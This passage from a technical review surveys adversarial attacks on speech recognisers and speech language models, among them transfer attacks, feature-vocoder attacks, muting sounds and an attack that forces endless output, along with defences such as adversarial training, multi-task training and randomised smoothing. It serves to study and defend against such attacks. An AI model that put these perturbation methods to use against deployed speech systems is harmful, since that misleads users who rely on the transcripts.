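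Guimarães and colleagues' keyword spotters did much better, labelling 79% to 95% of attacked clips correctly at a budget that probably corresponds to about 30 dB for typical speech. The models, languages and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large and fits the expectation that sentences are harder to protect than keywords. Doubling the number of training epochs did little to close the gap, lowering Whisper-Medium's WER on Polish under the transferred attack from 44.0% to 41.5%.

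Nafez and colleagues also tested their own training method, which uses perturbations computed partly on the public model, in ordinary background noise. Babble from other voices at 15 dB raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 on Polish from 12.2% to 22.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 16.8% to 20.7% after their method. In babble, their method also gave MMS a lower WER than ordinary fine-tuning did, but gave Whisper-Medium a slightly higher one (13.2% against 12.9%). Adversarial training can therefore reduce errors in noise, which partly offsets the errors it adds on clean speech. The test did not include a recogniser fine-tuned on recorded noise, which might have given the same benefit with less computation.

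### Training on a second task

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, tried to make a recogniser more robust without computing perturbations during training. They gave its network several tasks at once, in the hope that features useful for all of them would be harder to manipulate. A shared encoder processed the audio, a CTC component and an attention-based decoder each learned to transcribe it, and a classifier learned to tell American from Indian accents. The most robust version minimised

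$$L = 0.35\,L_{\text{CTC}} + 0.35\,L_{\text{decoder}} + 0.30\,L_{\text{accent}}$$

They attacked about 1,000 Common Voice recordings with targeted PGD and full access to the weights. The figures are WER against the attacker's phrase, so higher is better for the defender:

| Tasks in training | Component that transcribes | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | CTC | 37.53% | 7.14% |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35% | 49.79% |
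| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.55% | 20.40% |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 99.95% | 63.29% |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 97.60% | 57.75% |
| All three | Decoder | 100.65% | 67.04% |

The improvement depends on removing the CTC component after training. Recognisers often combine CTC with a decoder, but when Das and Chau used both during recognition, the attacker could control the transcript through CTC, and the result was worse than with the decoder alone. They suggest this happens because CTC tends to make overconfident predictions.

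Robustness also depended on how the tasks were weighted. In training without CTC, giving accent classification between 20% and 40% of the weight made the attack harder than giving it none, but 10% made the attack slightly easier and 50% made almost no difference.

Multi-task training is less demanding than adversarial training and need not harm clean accuracy. One version trained on the decoder and accent tasks had a clean WER of 15.86%, against 16.62% for the decoder alone. But the defence only slowed the attacker. With all three tasks, WER against the attacker's phrase fell from 73.70% after 1,500 steps to 67.04% after 2,000, so a longer attack would probably have come closer to that phrase. The tables don't give the WER against the spoken words under attack, and the study didn't include an adversarially trained recogniser or a language model, so it can't show whether multi-task training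 could replace adversarial training.

### Larger budgets, other measures and masked perturbations

Żelasko and colleagues preferred to process the audio before recognition, partly because adversarial training can fail against attacks that weren't used in training. For sentences, as for keywords, however, changing the attack's search algorithm made little difference when the loudness limit stayed the same. Nafez and colleagues ran eight attacks on the public Whisper-Medium model, including versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack they had adapted to sentences. With their training method, the WER on Polish was between 22.5% and 26.0% under all eight.

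Results depended much more on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Whisper-Medium only on perturbations computed on the public model. Under that kind of attack, this narrower training gave a WER of 22.4% on Polish, compared with 44.0% after standard adversarial fine-tuning. When the attacker had the fine-tuned model's own weights, the narrower training did worse, with a WER of 65.8% compared with 57.0%.

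Larger budgets can remove the protection altogether. At a budget of 0.1, five times the largest in its training, Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned recogniser had a WER of 10.03% against the attacker's phrase, compared with 17.19% with noise alone. The attacker therefore got closer to the chosen phrase after adversarial training than before it. The versions with a fine-tuned denoiser resisted the attack better, but the denoiser had already trained on stored attacks at 0.1. Perturbations of this size are about as loud as typical speech.

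Nafez and colleagues tested a smaller increase in attack loudness, from 12 dB in training to 17 dB. They report that their method stayed robust, but only against attacks computed on the public model.

There is less evidence about attacks limited by other measures of size. Both studies capped the change to each audio sample in their adversarial fine-tuning and tests. They capped the perturbation's total length (its L2 norm) instead only in some of the stored attacks on which Joshi and colleagues first trained their denoiser. Das and Chau used a cap on total length in their tests, which allows an attacker to concentrate the change in a few places. Their limit of 2.0 allows an attacker to change 100 samples by 0.2 each, ten times the largest change in Joshi and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning. No study in this section tested an adversarially trained recogniser against attacks limited only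 by total length.

Perturbations hidden by auditory masking are another gap in the evidence. Qin and colleagues' attack puts more of the perturbation under loud sounds, where it may exceed a fixed cap per sample. Żelasko and colleagues ran this attack on noise-trained recognisers. Joshi and colleagues used the same 100 recordings and FGSM and PGD budgets but left out the masking attack, and none of the later studies here included it.

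### Speech rebuilt from altered features

Liao and colleagues (2026) tested adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, a smaller member of the Whisper family, with several known attacks and their own feature-vocoder attack. Their attack alters features that a large speech network computes from the recording and rebuilds the audio from them. They computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small and then tried it on the defended versions. These are the word error rates on LibriSpeech, with ordinary adversarial training in the last column:

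| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% |
| PGD with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% |
| VMI-FGSM, designed to transfer between models | 78.84% | 30.29% |
| Muting Whisper, a fixed sound placed before the speech | 99.52% | 6.11% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 9.38% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.43% | 71.26% |

Adversarial training worked well against most of the attacks that add a signal, but it reduced the WER under the feature-vocoder attack by only four percentage points. Three other forms of adversarial training left the WER at 67% or higher. In Mandarin, the share of wrong characters fell from 72.25% to 66.57%. When the researchers removed the part of the attack that aims for wrong transcripts, the WER was only 6.6%, so rebuilding the audio was not enough to cause these errors.

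The rebuilt speech still sounded natural. Ten listeners could not distinguish the original from the attacked recording in 86% of pairs, and people who transcribed the attacked speech had a WER of 5.47%. The attack also worked when the speech was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a phone microphone. In this preliminary test of 100 sentences, WER was 78.23% for attacked speech and 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way.

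Adversarial training probably failed because rebuilt audio can differ from the original by far more than a small per-sample budget allows, even when a listener can't tell them apart. Training on added signals doesn't guarantee robustness to such changes. Training on rebuilt speech might help, but Liao and colleagues leave such defences to future work. They also didn't test a noise-augmented recogniser, so it is unknown whether training with random changes to the audio would have worked any better.

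The good results in the table also come from attacks made without using the defended model, and Nafez and colleagues' white-box tests show how much that can matter. For example, a new muting sound computed on the adversarially trained Whisper might work far better than the one that failed here.

### Blind spots away from the training data

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues argued that an adversarially trained model can remain vulnerable even to familiar attacks with perturbations no larger than those used in training. Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations only around the training examples, so the model may correctly classify an input unlike any of them but fail after a small perturbation. Zhang and colleagues called such inputs blind spots and studied them in image classifiers.

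In speech, a blind spot might be a speaker whose accent is missing from the training data, or a recording from an unfamiliar type of microphone. The studies above don't settle whether the objection holds for speech. Joshi and colleagues trained and attacked their recogniser on LibriSpeech, and Nafez and colleagues used Common Voice for both. Liao and colleagues also write of a "blind spot", but they mean that robustness tests overlook attacks that don't add noise. Their feature-vocoder attack started from ordinary audiobook sentences, so it isn't an example of this kind of blind spot either.

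A direct test would attack recordings from a familiar and an unfamiliar collection at the same SNR, using only those that the recogniser transcribes correctly before the attack. If the attack caused many more errors on the unfamiliar recordings, the objection would hold for speech. More varied training audio might then help, because the perturbations would start from a wider range of recordings. Guimarães and colleagues tried this for keyword spotting by combining adversarial training with noise, echo and speed changes, but their test clips also came from the same dataset as their training clips.

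## Are large models trained on varied audio safer under attack?

Large speech models trained on varied recordings make far fewer errors in ordinary noise than models trained on audiobooks, but they are about as easy to attack. In a 2022 test, a version of Whisper had a word error rate (WER) of 52% in white noise as powerful as the speech, compared with 89% for a recogniser trained on audiobooks. Under an adversarial perturbation with about 1/3,000 of the speech's power, Whisper's WER was 75% and the other recogniser's was 76%.

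OpenAI trained the English-only versions of Whisper on 438,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the multilingual versions on the same audio plus another 243,000 hours. OpenAI didn't add noise to the recordings, but they were made in many different conditions. Whisper is therefore a natural test of whether exposure to real noise also protects against attack. The test isn't controlled, because Whisper also differs from older recognisers in its size, languages and amount of transcribed speech.

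### Whisper in noise and under attack

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared nine versions of Whisper with a SpeechBrain Transformer trained on LibriSpeech. They ran an untargeted PGD attack with full access to the weights on 75 LibriSpeech recordings, and limited the perturbation's total energy. These are some of the word error rates:

| Recogniser | Weights | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
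|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 96.1% |
| Whisper small, English only | 244 million | 1.9% | 46.1% | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% |

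The two small versions of Whisper are closest to the SpeechBrain model in size and clean accuracy. Their WER was 37 and 43 points lower than SpeechBrain's in white noise but at most nine points lower under attack, and their larger size could account for that smaller gap.

Whisper's training therefore widened the gap between its robustness to random noise and its robustness to adversarial noise. On Whisper large, the attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB did slightly more damage than white noise at 0 dB, which has 10,000 times the power. On the SpeechBrain model, even a stronger attack, at 35 dB, did less damage than white noise at 0 dB.

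The 40 dB results may understate what an attacker can do. In a second test, Olivier and Raj capped the change to each audio sample at 0.0015, which they convert to an average SNR of 49 dB. Whisper medium's WER was 49.3%, compared with 38.9% in the 40 dB test. Any perturbation at 49 dB is also allowed under a 40 dB limit, so either the first attack failed to find more damaging perturbations or the conversion is wrong. The keyword-spotting budget was also 0.0015, which for typical speech corresponds to only about 30 dB.

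Whisper did somewhat better against a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. The attack produced the chosen sentence on all 17 recordings with the SpeechBrain model and on 9 to 17 with the different versions of Whisper. It also needed a perturbation with about three times the amplitude to succeed on Whisper large, at an average SNR of 26.6 dB instead of 37 dB. The English-only versions did not require a louder perturbation than the SpeechBrain model, so this benefit may come from training in many languages rather than from varied audio, though it is hard to be sure from 17 recordings. The paper gives 30 dB as the minimum SNR for a success, which is inconsistent with an average of 26.6 dB.

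Multilingual training also introduced a weakness. Unless the user sets the language, multilingual Whisper first identifies it from a list, much as a keyword spotter identifies a word. Perturbations at 45 dB that made Whisper medium misidentify the language raised its WER above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian. A single perturbation at almost 40 dB, applied to every recording, added 20 to 40 points to WER. Setting the language should prevent this attack.

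### Do the best models in noise also resist attacks best?

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested many more recognisers under 114 conditions, including noise, echo, accents and white-box attacks. The first two columns of the table show the increase in WER weighted by how much each condition degrades the audio. The last two show the unweighted increase in WER in percentage points, averaged over attacks between 10 and 40 dB. Lower values are better throughout.

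| Recogniser | Environmental noise | All ordinary conditions | Perturbation made for each recording | One perturbation for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 3.1 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper medium | 2.8 | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 4.2 | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Parakeet CTC | 4.2 | 15.9 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary | 4.4 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| HuBERT XL | 15.5 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 13.9 |
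| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 13.1 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 7.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19.0 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The five recognisers that did best in ordinary conditions, all from OpenAI and Nvidia, did worst when the attacker made a separate perturbation for each recording. Wav2vec 2.0 large, which was the weakest in noise, did best under this attack.

The two wav2vec 2.0 models come closest to a controlled comparison because they share a design. The self-trained one also learned from transcripts that a recogniser had produced. It did better in noise but worse under the attack on individual recordings. Extra training can therefore improve robustness to noise without improving robustness to attacks, but one pair of models doesn't show that extra training generally makes attacks easier.

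The reversal is less clear in Spanish, where the attack on individual recordings added 71.0 points to the WER of a large wav2vec 2.0 model and 65.0 to Whisper large's. It added 159.5 points to Whisper base's WER, which is possible only if the transcripts contained many inserted words. Such insertions probably make some of Whisper's averages look worse than a count of correctly recognised words would.

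Whisper did much better when one perturbation had to work on every recording. The attacker can't fit such a perturbation to the speech, so it is more like ordinary noise. But the fixed muting sound that Liao and colleagues tested still ruined the undefended Whisper-small's transcripts, in Mandarin as well as in English.

### Does size matter more than data?

Model size has the clearer benefit. Among the multilingual Whisper models, which were trained on the same data, WER under the 40 dB attack fell from 96.1% for the smallest to 34.1% for the largest. Shah and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more robust within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, though not within HuBERT. Across all their models, hours of training data had only a minor influence. This finding is a correlation among models that differ in many other ways, and hours of audio don't measure how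 varied or noisy it is.

A larger model may also just be harder to attack with a fixed number of steps. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, suggest that depth can mask the gradients without removing the errors. They tested seven recognisers, all trained on LibriSpeech, so differences in recording noise can't explain their results.

The ranking of the models changed with the attack. Transformers had lower error rates than LSTMs, an older recurrent design, under PGD but did worse under the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack succeeded on every recording with the two Transformers, at signal-to-noise ratios of 37 and 40 dB. With the two LSTMs, it succeeded on only 66% and 91% of recordings, even though the perturbations were much louder, at 14 and 23 dB. The wav2vec 2.0 models did best under a black-box genetic attack at 20 dB, with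 WERs of 11% to 17% against 21% to 25% for the others, but the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every recording with them as well.

Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC recognisers resist attacks better than those that write the transcript word by word, but their results for Parakeet are an exception. Its CTC version did slightly worse than the version with a different decoder, and far worse than wav2vec 2.0, which also uses CTC. The decoder therefore can't fully explain wav2vec 2.0's advantage. The ranking under the Carlini–Wagner attack is a reason to test that advantage with other attacks besides PGD.

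### Pre-training and attackers without the weights

Models such as Data2Vec, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learn by predicting hidden parts of unlabelled speech before engineers fine-tune them. This pre-training didn't protect the large keyword spotters that Guimarães and colleagues attacked. Without adversarial training, those spotters classified fewer than one clip in ten correctly.

Pre-training can also help an attacker who has no access to the final model's weights. Finding a perturbation by trial and error may take thousands of submissions, which the operator could notice or block. If perturbations transfer between models, the attacker can prepare one on a public model and submit it once. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of this risk for systems built on a shared pre-trained model.

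Untargeted attacks had often transferred between recognisers to some extent, but targeted attacks, which try to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, had not. When Olivier and Raj transferred a targeted attack between Transformers and LSTMs, WER against the attacker's phrase was 96% or more. Between two wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, that WER was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. The target model therefore transcribed some words of the phrase, even though the attacker had no access to its weights.

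Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, then computed perturbations for 85 recordings on two public models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and tried them on twelve others at 30 dB:

| Pre-training of the attacked recogniser | Recognisers | Match with the attacker's phrase | WER against the spoken words, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, as for the two public models | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
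| Other or more varied speech | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pre-training | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The match is 100% minus the WER against the attacker's phrase. One of the two models in the middle row is a version of WavLM, whose pre-training covered more varied speech and included removing noise. Its transcripts contained less of the attacker's phrase, but it still got the spoken words completely wrong. The lower match may have little to do with noise, since the model's pre-training data differed from that of the models used to compute the attack.

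Olivier and colleagues tested the effect of pre-training by comparing wav2vec 2.0 models with and without it. They measured an attack's success by the share of characters that matched, which is about 15% to 20% even for two unrelated sentences. When they built attacks on a pre-trained model fine-tuned on the full 960 hours and tried them on models with different pre-training, success reached 25% to 47%. Attacks from the same source models reached only 7% to 11% on models trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch were also less accurate on clean speech, which could have explained the difference, so the researchers attacked pre-trained models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcripts. These models were still vulnerable, though their clean accuracy was similar to or worse than that of the models trained from scratch, so pre-training is the likely cause of the vulnerability.

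Olivier and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models learn more of the same features. Transcription needs only some of the information in speech, so two recognisers trained from scratch can rely on different parts of it. Pre-training by predicting hidden audio requires more of that information, which leaves the models less room to differ. An attack that forces a whole chosen sentence depends on many features, so it should transfer only between very similar models. Consistent with this, an attack that only had to add the word "But" at the start of a transcript transferred in 18% of cases between small recognisers without pre-training. The researchers didn't measure the overlap of features directly.

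### From a public recogniser to a private one

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser for their own language and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues tested whether more fine-tuning audio would protect these private models from attacks computed on the public one. They fine-tuned Whisper-Medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Clean WER kept improving, but between 30 and 1,000 hours, WER under the transferred attack fell by only four or five points and was still about 82%.

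Their own method, TransferBreaker, trains against such attacks directly. For each mini-batch, the program chooses at random between two kinds of perturbation. One uses gradients only from the public model, whose weights stay fixed. The other mixes in gradients from the recogniser being trained, whose share rises from 5% to 50% over ten steps. The program then minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + 4\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_\theta(x+\delta)-h_{\text{public}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

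The first two terms are the losses on the clean and perturbed recordings. In the third, $h$ is the list of $d$ values that a recogniser's encoder computes from the audio. This term keeps the private model's values for a perturbed recording close to the public model's values for the clean one. Removing it raised Whisper-Medium's WER on Polish under the transferred attack from 24.2% to 28.4%.

The table gives average WER under untargeted attacks at 27 dB. The first two columns cover all twelve combinations of model and language, the third covers six and the last covers four:

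| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack from the public model | Attack from the attacker's own defended copy | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Standard adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% | 57.8% |

TransferBreaker raised clean WER by 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning, less than standard adversarial fine-tuning did. Its large advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning holds only against an attacker who uses the public model unmodified. An attacker who knows the method can apply it to other speech and compute perturbations on the resulting copy, which reduces the advantage to about two points. An attacker who has the private weights eliminates it. Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so the results don't show how well TransferBreaker would stop an attacker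 from making the model output a chosen sentence.

### Newer speech language models

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) studies the pre-trained models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Its tests include keyword spotting at 30 dB, and it counts a clip as robust only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. It compares defences only within each pre-trained model, so that differences in pre-training are not mistaken for the effect of a defence.

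Some newer systems use a tokeniser to turn speech into discrete units for a large language model, which can also answer questions about the audio. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tested such systems with perturbations designed to change these units and transfer between models. WER averaged 58.30% across eleven combinations of model and dataset, compared with 38.66% and 16.76% under two other attacks. In a test with 100 audio questions, the average score of four models fell from 7.58 to 5.48. When the units were wrong, the language model could rarely recover what the speaker had said.

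## Can random noise at recognition time do what noise in training does not?

Random noise at recognition time can provide a guarantee that noise in training can't, but only against very quiet perturbations. In randomised smoothing, a system runs a keyword spotter on many noisy copies of a clip and takes the most common answer. A theorem then gives a size below which no perturbation can change that answer. Whole sentences have only a weaker guarantee, which has proved to need too much computation to calculate. In tests from 2021, however, adding noise both in training and at recognition forced attackers to use perturbations about ten times as large.

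### A majority vote with a guarantee

Where Żelasko and colleagues used a single noisy run, randomised smoothing uses many. If $f$ is an ordinary keyword spotter, the smoothed spotter $g$ gives the answer that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\eta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is drawn independently for each audio sample. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them by counting how often each answer occurs over many runs.

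Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the normal quantile. If only $p_A$ is known, $p_B$ can be replaced by its upper bound, $1-p_A$, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the spotter answers "stop" on 90% of the noisy copies, the radius is $0.01 \times 1.28$, or about 0.013.

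The proof compares the noisy copies of the original clip with those of the perturbed clip. When the perturbation is short relative to $\sigma$, the two sets overlap heavily, so a network that answers "stop" on most of the first must also do so on many of the second. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the perturbation $\delta$. The probability of "stop" then falls to

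$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.005 can lower the winning label's share from 90% to no less than 78%, which is still a majority. A perturbation of length 0.013 can lower it to one half, where the guarantee no longer holds.

This formula also estimates the distance to the nearest error when a network's boundary is flat. For the smoothed spotter, it gives a guaranteed minimum distance whatever the boundary's shape, and the guarantee holds against any search algorithm, including future ones. It doesn't cover echo, changes of speed or rebuilt speech.

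Smoothing doesn't make every classifier harder to attack. Cohen and colleagues show that a two-class linear classifier gives the same answers with or without it. Smoothing helps when the inputs a classifier gets wrong occupy only small regions near a clip, because few of the noisy copies fall in those regions.

### How quiet is a guaranteed perturbation?

A radius of 0.013, spread evenly over a one-second clip, allows each sample to change by about 0.0001, or roughly three steps of 16-bit audio. If the speech has a power of 0.01, that is an SNR of 60 dB. Listeners in Kavalerov and colleagues' test could hear hiss at 25 dB, which has about 56 times the amplitude relative to the speech. Guimarães and colleagues used a budget of 0.0015 per sample, which allows a perturbation 15 times as large as the radius.

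Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, computed certificates for a small keyword spotter on the twelve classes of Speech Commands. They scaled every recording to the same average level, trained with Gaussian noise and ran the spotter 10,000 times per clip to estimate the probabilities. Certified accuracy here is the share of clips with a correct answer and a radius above zero. The SNR of the noise follows from their scaling, in which speech has a root-mean-square level of 1:

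| Noise, σ | SNR of the noise | Certified accuracy | Median SNR of the guaranteed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 52 dB | 92.25% | 84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 46 dB | 92.55% | 78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 92.65% | 71.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 34 dB | 92.10% | 65.9 dB |

The speech here has ten times the amplitude it has in the worked example, so noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.01 is 20 dB quieter relative to the speech.

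The spotter handled all four noise levels easily, so the number of runs probably limited the radius more than the spotter did. Even if all 10,000 runs give the same answer, the statistical test's lower bound on the probability of that answer is only 99.93%, which limits the radius to $3.2\sigma$. The median radius in every row equals this maximum. Ten times as many runs would raise the maximum by only 19%.

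At this ceiling, the perturbation covered by the guarantee is always about 32 dB quieter than the noise for a one-second clip. To guarantee an answer against perturbations 30 dB quieter than the speech, the noise would have to be about 2 dB louder than the speech. Park and colleagues didn't test noise anywhere near that level, and few keyword spotters would give the same answer in almost every run with that much noise.

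If the audio is processed after the noise is added, the certificate remains valid but covers the processing and the spotter together. When Park and colleagues clipped each noisy sample to between −1 and 1, certified accuracy at the lowest noise level fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. With speech at a level of 1, clipping cuts off many of its peaks and distorts the speech that the network receives.

### Why the network must first train on the noise

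The theorem guarantees that the majority answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct. A network trained without Gaussian noise may mislabel most of the noisy copies, and the guarantee then applies to the wrong word. If it labels 60% of the copies correctly, the radius at a $\sigma$ of 0.01 is only 0.0025, a fifth of the radius at 90%. At 50% or less, there may be no radius.

Noise augmentation is therefore part of this defence. It makes the individual runs accurate, and voting over accurate runs makes the system resistant to small perturbations. Training on everyday noise may not be enough. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with speaker recognition, fine-tuned its network further before smoothing it, even though the network had already been trained on recorded noise and echo.

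Louder noise gives a larger radius for the same probability but makes each run less accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on photographs, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

### Voting word by word

A majority vote works for a keyword because there are only a few possible answers, but a sentence has far too many possible transcripts for a vote to work. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy runs typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable recognisers. If each word had an independent 73% chance of being right, a 20-word sentence would be transcribed perfectly about once in 540 runs.

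Individual words repeat much more often than whole transcripts, so Olivier and Raj voted on words with ROVER. The US standards institute NIST introduced this program in 1997 to combine the output of different recognisers. ROVER starts with one transcript and aligns each of the others with it, using word timings and minimising substitutions, insertions and deletions. It then chooses the most frequent word at each position. Suppose three runs give "open the front door", "open a front door" and "open the front floor". No transcript occurs twice, but the vote gives "open the front door".

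These are the word error rates on clean LibriSpeech recordings with Gaussian noise added at recognition. Without the noise, DeepSpeech 2's word error rate was 9.7%.

| DeepSpeech 2 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on whole transcripts, 100 runs | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER, 16 runs | 20% | 50% |
| Noise training, one run | 11% | 16% |
| Noise training and ROVER, 16 runs | 9% | 12% |

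Most of the improvement came from noise training. At the higher noise level, it lowered WER by 47 points, and voting then lowered it by another four. Voting without noise training lowered it by only 13. At the lower noise level, a vote of 16 runs left 20% of the words wrong. It would have left fewer than 5% wrong if errors were independent between runs. The same words must therefore fail in most runs, and voting can't correct those.

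Noise training took only one epoch of fine-tuning. For recognisers that can't be retrained, Olivier and Raj tried a conventional noise-removal filter before recognition. With the filter and voting, the word error rate at the higher noise level was 26% for DeepSpeech 2 and 15% for a Transformer.

### What an adaptive attacker can still do

Random noise makes an attacker's gradients unreliable because they change from run to run. Olivier and Raj's adaptive attacks averaged the gradients of 16 noisy runs at every step. Untargeted PGD at 35 dB raised the WER of their defended recogniser to 34% with this averaging and 29% without it.

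They attacked 100 recordings, using 50 steps of PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack with no limit on loudness. The results for a $\sigma$ of 0.02 separate the parts of the defence. WER is against the spoken words and capped at 100%:

| Defence | No attack | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 30 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | SNR of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
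| Noise training only | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Noise at recognition only | 72% | 79% | 82% | 87% | 96% | 10 dB |
| Both | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Both, with ROVER | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |

Under the full defence, the targeted attack still produced nearly all of the chosen phrase, with a WER of 6% measured against that phrase. However, the perturbation's amplitude had to be about nine times as large, which lowered the SNR from 27 to 8 dB. With the noise-removal filter instead of noise training, the amplitude had to be nearly 13 times as large, and the SNR fell to 5 dB. Olivier and Raj summarise this as a tenfold increase.

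They also report that WER under untargeted attack improved by 30% to 50%. In the table, the relative reduction is 40% to 48% between 25 and 35 dB, but only 23% at 20 dB. Even at 25 dB, the WER is still 60%, so the transcript is of little use.

Noise training alone accounted for 12 of the 19 dB gained against the targeted attack, and noise at recognition added the other 7. The 12 dB is much more than the roughly 3 dB that Pizzi and colleagues found at best, perhaps because Olivier and Raj trained on Gaussian noise and tested an older recogniser. Voting added nothing against this attack, so its main benefit was to make transcripts more accurate when there was no attack.

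Olivier and Raj put the SNR of this recognition noise at 7 to 11 dB for most recordings, so the successful perturbations were about as loud as the noise. In *Never Stop Speaking* (August 2026), Cheng, Xiang and colleagues found a similar relation in speech language models, which answer spoken questions aloud. Their attack made a model continue its answer, mostly with silence, until it reached a length limit. It succeeded on 87% of clips with one model and 84% with another, without changing any audio sample by more than 0.0001.

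Cheng and colleagues then added random noise to the finished attack recordings. The attack still worked under weak noise and began to fail only when the noise was nearly as large as the perturbation. Noise that small would hardly affect recognition, but the attacker in this test had not prepared for it. An attacker who expected the noise could average over it, as Olivier and Raj did, or use a louder perturbation.

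### Does any guarantee cover the transcript?

Olivier and Raj proved a guarantee about transcripts staying close to a reference sentence $s$, but no guarantee covers the exact transcript. If a noisy run has a probability $p$ above one half of giving a transcript whose WER against $s$ is below $k$, that probability stays above one half for every perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With a ten-word sentence and a $k$ of 20%, the result still permits one wrong word, which could turn "lock the door" into "unlock the door". The reference is the recogniser's own voted transcript, so it may already contain mistakes.

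The radius doesn't grow with the length of the recording, although the total energy of the speech does. The radius of 0.013 from the keyword example corresponds to 60 dB for one second of speech but 72 dB for fifteen. Useful certificates need tens of thousands of runs per sentence, so Olivier and Raj didn't compute any. Their evidence that smoothing protects a recogniser comes entirely from testing it against attacks.

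### A direct comparison from 2026

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, tested noise training, recognition-time smoothing and adversarial training under the same attack. Their system is a spoken-dialogue model that listens while it talks. The attacker knew the defence and kept the perturbation below the level at which the speech should mask it. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen response, and the WER without an attack:

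| Defence | Successful attacks | Clean WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Gaussian noise in training | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing of the input | 28.9% | 9.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Their own noise training | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Smoothing stopped more attacks than ordinary noise training but fewer than adversarial training, and it had the highest clean WER. The best result came from training with noise shaped to match both human hearing and the model's internal representation of sound, plus a penalty when the noise changed the model's output. This method adds no noise at recognition time and took 1.4 times as long to train as the undefended model, compared with 3.4 times for PGD training.

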